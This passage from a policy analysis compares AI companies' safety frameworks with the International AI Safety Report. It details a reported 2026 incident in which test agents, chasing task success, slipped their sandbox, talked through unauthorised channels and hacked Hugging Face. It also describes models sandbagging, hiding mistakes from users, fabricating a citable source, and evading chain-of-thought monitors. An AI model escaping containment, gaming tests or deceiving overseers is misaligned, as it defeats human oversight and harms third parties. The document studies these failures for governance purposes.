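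Anthropic's equivalent threshold, for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, has the same blind spots.

### Autonomy and self-replication

Magic's framework lists "autonomous replication and adaptation", Microsoft's lists "advanced autonomy", and G42's lists "autonomous operation". OpenAI defines replication in the most detail, as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, and acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, while committing illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The definition applies whether someone instructs the model to do this or it acts on its own initiative.

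Replication is the proxy that most closely matches the Report's definition of loss of control, and evaluators can test each of its steps separately. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but were less consistent on other steps.

A threshold for replication would not cover harm a model could do from inside the company that runs it. For example, a model that wrote part of its developer's monitoring software could weaken that software without copying itself. The broader terms "advanced autonomy" and "autonomous operation" would cover such a model if it worked for long periods without supervision. But these terms also cover harmless work, so reaching a threshold based on them would be weak evidence of danger.

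### Misalignment and instrumental reasoning

Google DeepMind's framework addresses misalignment by focusing on a model's ability to reason instrumentally, for example to deceive an overseer to serve its own aim. Measuring this ability helps to show whether a model could undermine oversight. It is harder to test whether the model would do so, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

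Anthropic's misalignment threshold covers heavily used systems capable of sabotage. It is unusual because it considers the deployment environment, one of the Report's three conditions. But it could exclude a prototype that nobody relies on yet, no matter how dangerously the prototype behaves.

OpenAI approaches the risk differently in its Frontier Governance Framework, whose three tiers for loss of control describe a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive, and its potential for unauthorised action:

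- Tier 1: the model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it heavily.
- Tier 2: the model broadly matches a human expert on long and complex work, and can reliably evade detection by a variety of methods.
- Tier 3: the model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

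The Tier 2 methods include monitoring the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer or act. A model must therefore be both skilled and stealthy to fit the Tier 2 description. A model that openly broke its rules where nobody was watching might not fit it.

OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. Loss of control therefore has a criterion and a response, so it counts as covered. But the promise is the same for every risk in the document, and the tiers have no specific measures of their own.

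Google DeepMind has a critical level for misalignment and Anthropic ties safeguards to its threshold, so both companies also cover the risk, at least partly.

### OpenAI's research categories

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classes most of the abilities on the Report's list as research categories, which carry weaker commitments than its tracked categories.

OpenAI makes an ability a tracked category only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must meet the company's high threshold for severity, it must not be achievable with existing tools such as those available in 2021, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

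For a tracked category, OpenAI measures the ability at every deployment the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. For a research category, it promises to study the threat further, develop better tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The table shows the four research categories most relevant to loss of control. OpenAI's list of measures is headed "potential response".

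| Research category | Ability | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in safety tests than in real conditions, so that the tests mislead | Use tests that overcome the problem, or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability |
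| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Make it a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with other models that monitor it, or sabotaging safeguards | Require safeguards that withstand the behaviour, if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |

Together, these four categories cover deception, evasion of oversight, long autonomous operation and persistence, so they match the Report's scenario much better than self-improvement does. But the responses have gaps. Two depend on the model's level in another category, so a model that was extremely good at evading oversight but only moderately good at biology, hacking and research would trigger neither. For self-replication, the response is to start tracking the ability, so OpenAI would write the thresholds only after it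 had reason to want them.

The framework's earlier version tracked self-improvement, long-range autonomy and replication as a single category, Model Autonomy. OpenAI split them up in April 2025 because it considered the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication too immature. This is reasonable, because a threshold for an ability that nobody can measure would be arbitrary, but it means the dangers that are hardest to measure get the weakest commitments. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them, so better measurement may not arrive before it is needed.

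The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the new version for addressing misalignment inside the company, but points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against it. The commentary also objects that OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that the safeguards work.

### The Hugging Face incident as a check on the proxies

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to find out what its models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated with one another, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of both Hugging Face and OpenAI. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of this activity, and Sol agents also took part. The agents were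 mainly looking for ways to pass the test, and nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

Warning signs appeared before the intrusion. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, and an OpenAI team observed such messages and forbidden internet access later that month. In early July the company treated a related outage as a security problem, fixed the problems it found, and resumed the tests. The main intrusion into Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

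Cybersecurity was the framework category that most clearly applied, and OpenAI had already assessed Sol as High in it. OpenAI had anticipated the danger in its description of the High threshold, warning that a model able to get around isolation and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all its other risks. But the framework requires safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment", and the agents were in a test.

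OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes between research, when the company trains and tests a model, and internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work. If the same distinction applied in July, the requirement had not yet taken effect when the agents broke out. The High security standard does apply during development, so it was probably the main requirement in force. OpenAI had tested the isolation of its systems beforehand, but the isolation failed.

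OpenAI was also not monitoring the tests. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A framework built on capability thresholds is vulnerable to this kind of error because the company uses an estimate of a model's abilities to decide how much protection the model needs. In this case, the model broke out during the tests meant to supply that estimate.

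The other proxies would have done little better:

- Automated AI research would not have detected the danger, because the agents did not need to be good researchers to break into a company.
- Self-replication fits poorly, since OpenAI describes agents gaining access to other systems, and does not report that a model copied its own weights.
- Long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards fit well. The agents carried out a cyberattack over several days without human direction, and got around the measures that were supposed to contain them. But OpenAI treats both as research categories.
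- The tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework might not have identified the model as dangerous. OpenAI later found that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, so the agents had not shown the stealth that Tier 2 describes.

The Frontier Governance Framework also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only in some cases, so it is unclear whether it covered the research model.

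The incident was not a loss of control in the Report's sense. OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the research model's weights, so regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as the published account shows, extremely costly. The account also does not suggest that the agents were trying to escape human control for its own sake. OpenAI attributes their behaviour partly to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended shortcut to a high score. Some agents noticed that the activity was unauthorised and refused to take part.

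But all three of the Report's conditions were partly met. The agents had strong hacking skills, they tended to pursue their task beyond its limits, and flaws in the test environment gave them access to the outside world. The incident also weakens one part of the February judgement, that systems could not yet combine the relevant abilities over time in the real world. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that present abilities make loss-of-control incidents possible.

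Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own account is therefore the main source for how the behaviour developed in May and June.

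### What changed after the incident

OpenAI now monitors the chain of thought whenever a model with at least Sol's abilities uses tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or evaluation. For models in Astra's class, it does so during all tool use. The monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing power, according to Constantin. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

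The company is also expanding training tests that reward models for recognising a broken or impossible task and then asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other new exercises teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, because agents in the incident had adopted goals from one another.

Besides training its frontier models offline, by November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from there to release. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. The company now regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research systems so that it can find weaknesses first.

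These measures address the main gap that the incident exposed, because they apply during research, before deployment. The monitoring rule works like an if-then commitment, with Sol's ability as the threshold. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". But it announced these changes in separate posts, so anyone who reads only the April 2025 version of the framework will underestimate what the company now promises.

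The changes were also a response to Astra's possible Critical abilities, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Delaying Astra gave OpenAI time to strengthen protections against both unauthorised actions by the model and misuse by customers.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed similar incidents, months after they happened. Anthropic's misalignment threshold was in its policy before the intrusion at Hugging Face, so the threshold was not a response to that intrusion.

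On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a procedure for disclosing misalignment. Its researchers report unexpected behaviour to senior safety and alignment staff, who decide whether to investigate further. The company hopes other developers will adopt similar standards.

### The evidence on reliability

An AI system is reliable if it works as its developer or user intends. The International AI Safety Report describes several kinds of failure that have already caused harm. For example, chatbots have cited non-existent precedents in legal briefs and invented a reduced fare for bereaved passengers. These fabrications, often called hallucinations, are hard to notice because models present them as confidently as true statements.

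Misleading advice is especially serious in medicine. Leading models can pass medical exams, but in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Exams test knowledge with well-formed questions, but a patient may leave out an important symptom or misunderstand the reply.

AI also writes a great deal of software, and its code often contains bugs, including security flaws that attackers can exploit.

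Errors are more dangerous in AI agents because agents act on their own, and a person may have no chance to catch an error before it causes harm. In one documented case, an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. When several agents work together, one agent's error can spread to the others. Agents built on the same model may also fail in the same way at the same time.

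AI systems became more reliable in 2025. Hallucinations became less common. A year earlier, coding agents had been reliable only on jobs that take a human programmer less than ten minutes, but now they were reliable on some that take about thirty. But failure rates still rose with task length, and no combination of methods could ensure the high reliability needed for critical uses. Bengio and colleagues also note that evaluations of agents' reliability are limited and lack common standards.

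OpenAI's disclosures in September 2026 provide more recent evidence, mostly from individual cases. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that some models hid mistakes from users. In October 2025, while OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public information, the model could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite that file as its source. OpenAI warns that these cases do not show how often its models misbehave.

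According to the Hugging Face investigation, 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed through their unauthorised channel during the incident, so this communication was concentrated on tasks that the agents kept failing but did not stop attempting.

OpenAI also measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding systems during this test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software, so reliable behaviour can depend heavily on the product around a model.

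### Where companies deal with reliability

Apart from Cohere's provision on insecure code, the frameworks in the Report's table have no entry for reliability. Companies deal with it mainly in other documents, such as system cards, which often include tests of factual accuracy. A developer can use these tests to show that a new model makes fewer errors than the last, but system cards rarely give an error rate above which the company would withhold the model.

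Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, set aims for how honest models should be with users, and Anthropic's Usage Policy requires human review of high-risk uses. OpenAI's new misalignment reports cover real incidents, but only those that the company notices and classes as misalignment.

Developers also work on reliability directly. The UK government's Second Key Update describes training models to give truthful information and decline tasks beyond their abilities, as well as tools that detect factual errors in their output. Training relies heavily on people who rate a model's answers, and their ratings can be inconsistent or mistaken. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which such feedback made systems better at convincing people that their answers were right but did not make the answers more accurate.

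The verdict for OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore "covered in another document". The same verdict applies to Google DeepMind if its model cards report on accuracy, which needs to be checked for each model.

### Why capability thresholds do not fit reliability

Reliability failures happen when people use a model for something it cannot do well enough. A capability threshold triggers a response when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. Because a more capable model will often make fewer reliability errors, a company has no reason to expect such a threshold to detect them.

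Total harm can still grow as models improve, because people use better models more often and for more important tasks. Suppose one model answers a million medical questions a year and gets 10% of them wrong, which makes 100,000 wrong answers. Its successor gets only 2% wrong, but people trust it more and ask it 20 million questions, so it gives 400,000 wrong answers. A company would therefore need to know how widely people use a model, as well as how capable it is.

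The frameworks' definitions of severe harm also exclude most reliability failures. The threshold in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses, which is lower than in its Preparedness Framework, but the harm must come from a single incident. A chatbot that misled thousands of patients in separate conversations might cause more than 50 deaths without any one incident reaching the threshold.

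A minimum standard for each use would suit reliability better. A company could promise, for example, not to offer a medical assistant until its rate of harmful answers fell below a stated figure, and to withdraw it if the rate rose back above it. Choosing the figure would be difficult, and the company would have to keep measuring after launch because some failures appear only in real use.

This kind of commitment would also reflect that whether a model is reliable enough depends on how it is used. A 2% error rate might be acceptable in a tool that suggests films but not in one that recommends drug doses. Capability thresholds don't capture this difference because they apply to the model, which may be the same in both products.

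### Does work on misalignment catch the worst failures?

A defender of the frameworks could reply that ordinary errors are a product quality issue, and that the frameworks already cover the most dangerous failures of agents as misalignment. The Hugging Face incident partly supports this. The agents' inability to solve their tasks was a reliability problem, which became dangerous when they pursued forbidden alternatives. OpenAI classed the behaviour as misalignment and responded by changing its training and monitoring.

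Research also gives the reply some support. The Second Key Update cites a study in which models trained to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated topics. Bad work and bad behaviour are therefore harder to separate than the frameworks' categories suggest.

The table shows that the reply is weaker for other failures. The table's judgements are inferred from what the safeguards are designed to detect, except where OpenAI has disclosed a case.

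| Failure | Would work on misalignment catch it? |
|---|---|
| Agents break into another company's systems to pass a test | Yes, if monitoring is switched on |
| A model uploads a file so that it can cite it | Yes, and OpenAI disclosed it as misalignment |
| A model hides a mistake from a user | The concealment, yes; the original mistake, not necessarily |
| An agent exposes a private image while doing its task | Probably not, unless a monitor also looks for privacy breaches |
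| One agent's honest error spreads to others working with it | Probably not |
| A chatbot confidently invents a legal precedent | Probably not |

The first three failures involve an attempt to get around a rule or conceal something. Chain-of-thought monitoring works well for these because a model may write down its plan to cheat before carrying it out. An agent that is simply wrong has no such plan, and its reasoning may look sensible to a monitor looking for deception.

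Some definitions of misalignment are broad enough to include these errors too. Bengio and colleagues apply the term to any tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. This would usually include a chatbot inventing a court case, since few users intend that. If "misalignment" includes every unwanted output, the reply is true by definition, but the frameworks do not cover misalignment in that sense. Their thresholds are for narrower dangers, such as stealth, sabotage and the undermining of oversight.

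Even protection against cheating and concealment comes mostly from measures outside the thresholds. OpenAI found the citation case while testing a model and disclosed it under a procedure that applies at every capability level. Its training of models to stop safely may prove the most useful measure for both problems, since an agent that admits it cannot finish a task is less likely to cheat or hand over a wrong answer.

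Frontier safety frameworks may not cover severe accidents caused by AI agents in critical settings. Researchers and companies are considering agents for financial services and energy management, where a single error could do severe damage. An agent that misread data and shut down part of a power grid might cause harm on the scale that the frameworks address. Anthropic's misalignment threshold comes closest to covering such a case because it takes account of heavy reliance and sensitive assets. But it also requires that the system could plausibly carry out sabotage, and a trusted agent could do the same damage by mistake.

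## Systemic risks: jobs, human autonomy and the environment

Capability thresholds are a poor fit for reliability risks because the harm depends on how people use a model, and they fit systemic risks even less well. The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists two systemic risks, labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy, and the 2025 edition also had a section on the environment. Companies study these risks and publish some of their findings, but they rarely commit to acting on them.

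### The evidence on jobs

The International AI Safety Report cites a study estimating that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging economies are highly exposed to general-purpose AI. A job is exposed if AI could technically do some of its tasks or help with them, so an exposed worker might lose work to AI or get more done with it.

The effect on employment depends largely on demand. Suppose AI makes a translation agency's staff 50% more productive. If customers order 20% more translations, the agency needs only 80% of its former staff. If orders double, it needs a third more staff than before. Most experiments in real workplaces have found smaller productivity gains, of 15–30%.

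Early national studies from Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI exposure or adoption and total employment, but the effects on particular kinds of work were clearer. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

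Economists disagree about how AI will affect wages and employment. Earlier waves of automation hurt the workers they displaced, but many workers later saw their real wages rise strongly. Some economists expect AI to follow a similar course, with modest effects overall. Others argue that if AI can eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people, it will also do most of the new work that automation creates, and wages and employment could fall significantly. Current employment figures cannot settle this dispute, because it is partly about what future systems will be able to do.

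The most detailed evidence from 2026 comes from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analysed US payroll records from ADP. The study found no widespread job losses associated with AI. But in June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people of the same age in less exposed occupations, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

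The 19% figure combines two changes. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations, not by a fifth, while it grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Combining the two assumes that the exposed occupations would otherwise have grown like the rest.

Employers appear to have adjusted to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people, and base pay has changed much less than employment. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. Employment of young workers has also fallen in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well.

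The cause remains uncertain. Besides AI, possible causes include weak hiring in the technology industry, higher interest rates and remote work. Fortune (2026) reports that the pattern persisted when Brynjolfsson removed the technology sector and isolated the effects of remote work. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors nevertheless describe their results as patterns and do not claim that AI caused them. They give several reasons for caution:

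- The gap shrinks when they account for education. If exposed occupations employ more graduates, a general slump in graduate hiring could explain part of it.
- Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use.
- The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.
- Estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction but vary with the statistical method.

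Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the US and the UK, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. This agreement makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of one company's payroll data, but it does not identify the cause.

Fortune also describes a long-running dispute between Brynjolfsson and Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate and senior adviser to the 2026 edition. Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity far less than Brynjolfsson does. Smaller gains would not necessarily be good for workers. Productivity growth is one of the main ways automation can create new demand for labour, so if AI displaces some workers while adding little to output, less new work will replace the work they lost.

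### What companies do about jobs

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 has no provision on employment, but its threshold for automated research includes a test of whether AI can replace workers. A model meets this part of the threshold if it could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company is concerned that AI could then advance fast enough to bring other dangers sooner, so the policy makes no commitments to the people a model might replace.

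OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tracked or research category for jobs, and none of the four risks in its Frontier Governance Framework concerns them. Gradual economic change would also fit poorly with OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk, which require effects that are immediate or impossible to remedy. For the other ten companies, the best evidence is the Report's table, which has no entry on employment. Some of them have since updated their frameworks, so the new texts would need to be checked.

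On jobs, companies mainly provide data on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index that sorts conversations with Claude by the occupational tasks involved. OpenAI has contributed to a study of what people use ChatGPT for. The Report's comparison of AI adoption by country relies on Microsoft's estimates, which draw largely on anonymised data from Windows users.

These data are valuable because occupation-level figures on AI use are scarce, particularly outside the US. Most researchers have to rely on estimates of exposure, meaning what AI could do in a job rather than whether anyone uses it there. AI developers can see which tasks people bring to their systems, but not always what happens to their users' jobs afterwards.

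The frameworks do not require any company to publish this research. Anthropic could stop publishing the Economic Index without breaking any commitment in its framework, but the framework requires it to publish Risk Reports on catastrophic dangers every three to six months.

Anthropic is rated "covered in another document", with a note that the document is research and sets no rules. To give another company the same rating, a reader needs to find a publication about employment itself. A table of what people ask a chatbot is weak support, since it may contain nothing about jobs.

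Independent researchers already monitor outcomes for workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a Canaries Dashboard, produced with ADP Research, which tracks employment each month by age and exposure to AI. This monitoring would continue even if AI companies stopped publishing data. But payroll records do not show which AI tools an employer uses, if any, so researchers would need to combine them with data on AI use to link changes in hiring to changes in AI use.

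### How human autonomy differs from manipulation

Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as people's ability to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. It requires authentic beliefs and motives, the freedom and opportunity to act, and the competence to understand and plan. Manipulation damages autonomy by distorting what people believe or want, but people can also lose autonomy even when a system gives them accurate answers and nobody is trying to influence them.

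In one clinical study, for example, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI support was about 6% lower three months after they began using it. A threshold for harmful manipulation, such as Google DeepMind's, would not detect this problem, because an AI tool can cause it without deceiving anyone, even when it works very well.

The two risks overlap in chatbots that flatter their users or foster dependence, and the Report discusses these chatbots under both headings. Which risk a company's provision covers depends on what it tests. A provision on changing people's political beliefs does little to show whether a lonely user comes to rely on a chatbot, and one on emotional reliance may not cover propaganda.

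### The evidence on autonomy

People may lose skills when they regularly hand mental work to a machine. In a study of 666 people, those who used AI tools more heavily scored lower on a questionnaire about critical thinking. This is weaker evidence than the tumour study, because the participants assessed themselves and people who think less critically may be more inclined to use AI. Delegating work also frees time and attention for other tasks.

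Another concern is automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output without enough scrutiny. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. In another study, people who wrote with a chatbot shifted their opinions towards those it suggested.

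These findings bear on one of the most common safeguards, having a person check the AI's work. Anthropic's Usage Policy relies on it for high-risk uses. But reviewers may approve a mistake if they trust the system or if contradicting it would take a lot of work. Some researchers also worry that weaker decision-making skills could eventually leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, though Bengio and colleagues call such society-wide effects highly speculative.

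AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional engagement, have quickly become popular, and some apps have tens of millions of users. Some studies associate heavy use with greater loneliness and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on emotional dependence and social health. It is hard to tell cause from effect because people with existing vulnerabilities tend to use AI more. There are few long-term studies, and researchers have little access to data on real conversations.

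### OpenAI's testing for emotional reliance

OpenAI has published some of the missing data. By its estimate, possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appear in 0.03% of messages and among roughly 0.15% of the people who use it each week. About 0.07% of weekly users show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues calculate that this is about 490,000 people. On the same basis, just over a million users would show possible signs of heightened attachment. These numbers do not show that ChatGPT caused the attachment or the crises.

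In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs on new models. Such a test can show, for example, how a model replies to a user who says they would rather talk to it than to their friends, and whether it encourages dependence more than the previous model did.

This testing is outside the Preparedness Framework. Emotional reliance is neither a tracked category nor a research category, so the framework sets no level at which OpenAI would have to delay or restrict a model because of it. OpenAI can still act on a bad result, but nobody outside the company can tell in advance how bad a result would have to be for it to do so.

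OpenAI also covers human autonomy in its Model Spec, so the verdict for the company is "covered in another document". That verdict is better supported here than for jobs, because OpenAI tests its models for part of this risk before releasing them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no provision on human autonomy. The human review rule in Anthropic's Usage Policy addresses one part of the risk, reliance on AI for important decisions, so the verdict is partly "covered in another document". The verdict would extend further only if a separate document addressed companionship or loss of skills.

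Even good tests can miss some of these harms. In an experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. A company could therefore make its chatbot friendlier but less trustworthy without its usual tests showing a difference.

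### The environment

The 2025 edition found that AI's use of energy, water and raw materials was still growing, but the 2026 edition omitted the subject. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or roughly 1.5% of the world's consumption, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. These figures cover all data centres, including those that host websites and stream video, so AI accounts for only part of the total.

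Two trends that the 2026 edition discusses in other contexts are also relevant to environmental risk. The cost of training the most advanced models has grown by about 3.5 times a year since 2020, which suggests that training uses more resources over time, though cost is only a rough guide to electricity use. Developers also increasingly improve results by having models do more computing before they answer. This adds to the energy models use after release, when developers no longer control how many questions people ask.

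Large technology companies usually report sustainability totals for the whole company, which makes it difficult to separate AI from other services such as email or online storage. When an AI developer rents computing power from a cloud provider, the electricity it uses may appear in the provider's report, combined with that of many other customers. Comparing developers is even harder because, as the United Nations panel pointed out, there is no standard way to measure these effects.

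Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no environmental provision, and the Report's table shows none for the other companies. A company is marked "covered in another document" if it publishes a sustainability report that includes its AI data centres. A target in such a report can be a real commitment, but it applies to the whole company and falls due in a given year, so the company can miss it without having to change its plans for any model.

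### The other topics from the 2025 list

The four other systemic risks on the 2025 list also lie largely outside the frameworks. The research divide and market concentration concern who has the means to build AI. According to the Indian Express, the United Nations panel counted 59 notable models from US institutions in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world, and warned that concentration could weaken competition and democratic accountability. A developer is unlikely to set a threshold for its own market success, so these risks fall mainly to competition authorities and public investment. Privacy and copyright depend more on a company's own conduct, including what data it collects and trains on, but developers disclose little about that data. The EU's Code of Practice contains copyright commitments for its signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI,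 so a reader should check it and each company's privacy policy before recording either risk as absent.

### Why tests of one model cannot show systemic harm

An if-then commitment needs a property that the company can measure in its model, a level at which that property becomes dangerous, and a response that reduces the danger. Systemic risks make all three difficult. The table compares what a developer can measure in one model with what else it would need to know.

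| Risk | What tests of one model can show | What else determines the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Which work tasks the model can do, and at what cost | How many employers adopt AI, how they reorganise work, and whether demand grows |
| Human autonomy | Whether its replies encourage dependence or uncritical trust | How people's skills and habits change over years of using many products |
| Environment | The energy needed to train it and to answer a typical question | How many questions people ask, where the electricity comes from, and what other companies build |

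Developers can test a model on realistic work tasks, and the results give some indication of which occupations AI might affect, but they do not reliably predict employment or wages. The studies of freelance work found that the same technology reduced demand for some skills and increased it for others, and a benchmark score would not have shown which skills would gain or lose.

It is also unclear where the danger level would lie. The employment gap for young workers has widened gradually, by about four percentage points in the year to June 2026, and no single model release obviously accounts for it. Several companies' models were in use throughout. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be difficult to divide it among Claude, ChatGPT and software employers had built on either.

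Withholding a model would also do little to protect jobs if only one company did it. Many employers that wanted the model for customer service could buy a similar one elsewhere, and the company would lose their business. Anthropic makes a related argument about catastrophic risks, which it says depend on the actions of many developers.

A single model could cause a disaster by helping someone release a deadly pathogen, so testing that model reveals a danger even if every other company's models are safe. But job losses and electricity use add up across companies, so one model's share may look small even when the total is serious.

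This argument is weaker for human autonomy. If a chatbot encourages a user to withdraw from friends, one product has contributed directly to the harm, and its developer can look for the pattern in tests and conversations. OpenAI's figures on emotional attachment come from a single product. A company could therefore set a limit for this part of the risk, as it could for reliability. Slower effects, such as those on a generation of students who learn to write with AI, are much harder to attribute to one developer.

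Bengio and colleagues identify a similar limit in safeguards generally. Developers often layer independent safeguards so that if one fails, another may still prevent the harm. This approach, called defence in depth, mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and "may play less of a role in managing systemic risks". This is probably because the layers work by stopping a harmful event, such as a dangerous answer or the theft of a model. When a firm lawfully uses AI to do the work of ten junior employees, there may be no event that a filter or monitor should block.

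The same chapter lists if-then commitments among methods designed to address many types of risk, including systemic ones. The statements are compatible if such a commitment can use evidence from outside the model, such as a rise in dependence among a chatbot's users. The frameworks described in the Report mostly focus on the abilities of individual models, so companies would have to adapt the method to use it for systemic risks.

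### What a company could commit to

The most practical commitment would be to monitor effects after release and publish the results. Bengio and colleagues note that data on how AI adoption affects employment and wages would make these effects more visible and improve forecasts. A developer could promise to publish data every six months on the tasks and occupations for which people use its models, in a form that researchers could combine with payroll records. Anthropic already meets fixed deadlines for its Risk Reports, so a similar schedule for economic data seems feasible.

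To address risks to human autonomy, a company could give independent researchers privacy-protected data on how people use its chatbots, since the lack of such data is one of the main obstacles to research. It could also set a release condition for emotional reliance, such as a promise not to release a model that encouraged dependence more often than the previous one in the same tests. This would come much closer to an if-then commitment, although a chatbot might do well in short test conversations and still foster dependence over months of use.

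To show its environmental impact, a company could disclose the energy and water it uses to train each major model and to answer a typical request, along with the total number of requests. Without the total, a company could report that each answer had become more efficient while its overall consumption rose. A common measurement method would matter more than any one company's figures, because developers could otherwise choose the method that made them look best.

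Some proposals go beyond disclosure and suggest that companies pace the release of AI systems to give workers time to adapt, or concentrate on products that create new tasks for people alongside those they automate. Both are difficult to put into practice. It is often impossible to predict whether a system will replace workers or help them, and an application that threatens some jobs may also raise productivity. A company that slowed down alone would face the same competitive problem as one that withheld a model.

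Anthropic's policy contains a possible answer to that problem, though it applies only to catastrophic risks. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it when it can do so at similar or lower cost. Developers could adopt the same rule for economic and environmental data, so that when one company published more, the others would have to try to do the same. The first company would still have to publish without any assurance that the others would follow.

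Disclosure would not by itself reduce the harm. If the data showed that AI was closing off entry-level work, most of the possible responses would be up to governments, employers and schools, and the evidence for some of those responses is weak. Studies of retraining, one of the most common proposals, have found mixed results. Better data would help governments notice the change earlier and test which measures work.

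## Judging whether an omission is a defect

A framework that omits job loss or fake intimate images may have a gap, or it may be a specialised policy that leaves those subjects to other documents. Companies have a reasoned case for narrow frameworks, and OpenAI has published the tests it uses to decide what belongs in its own. Critics object that this approach favours hypothetical disasters over harms that people already suffer, and that the companies chose the tests themselves.

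### The case for a narrow framework

The fullest defence of omitting risks is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper points out that many developers already have general policies for a broad range of AI risks. A framework provides "an additional layer of scrutiny" for the few that ordinary risk management may not contain. On this view, an omission shows only that the company deals with the risk elsewhere.

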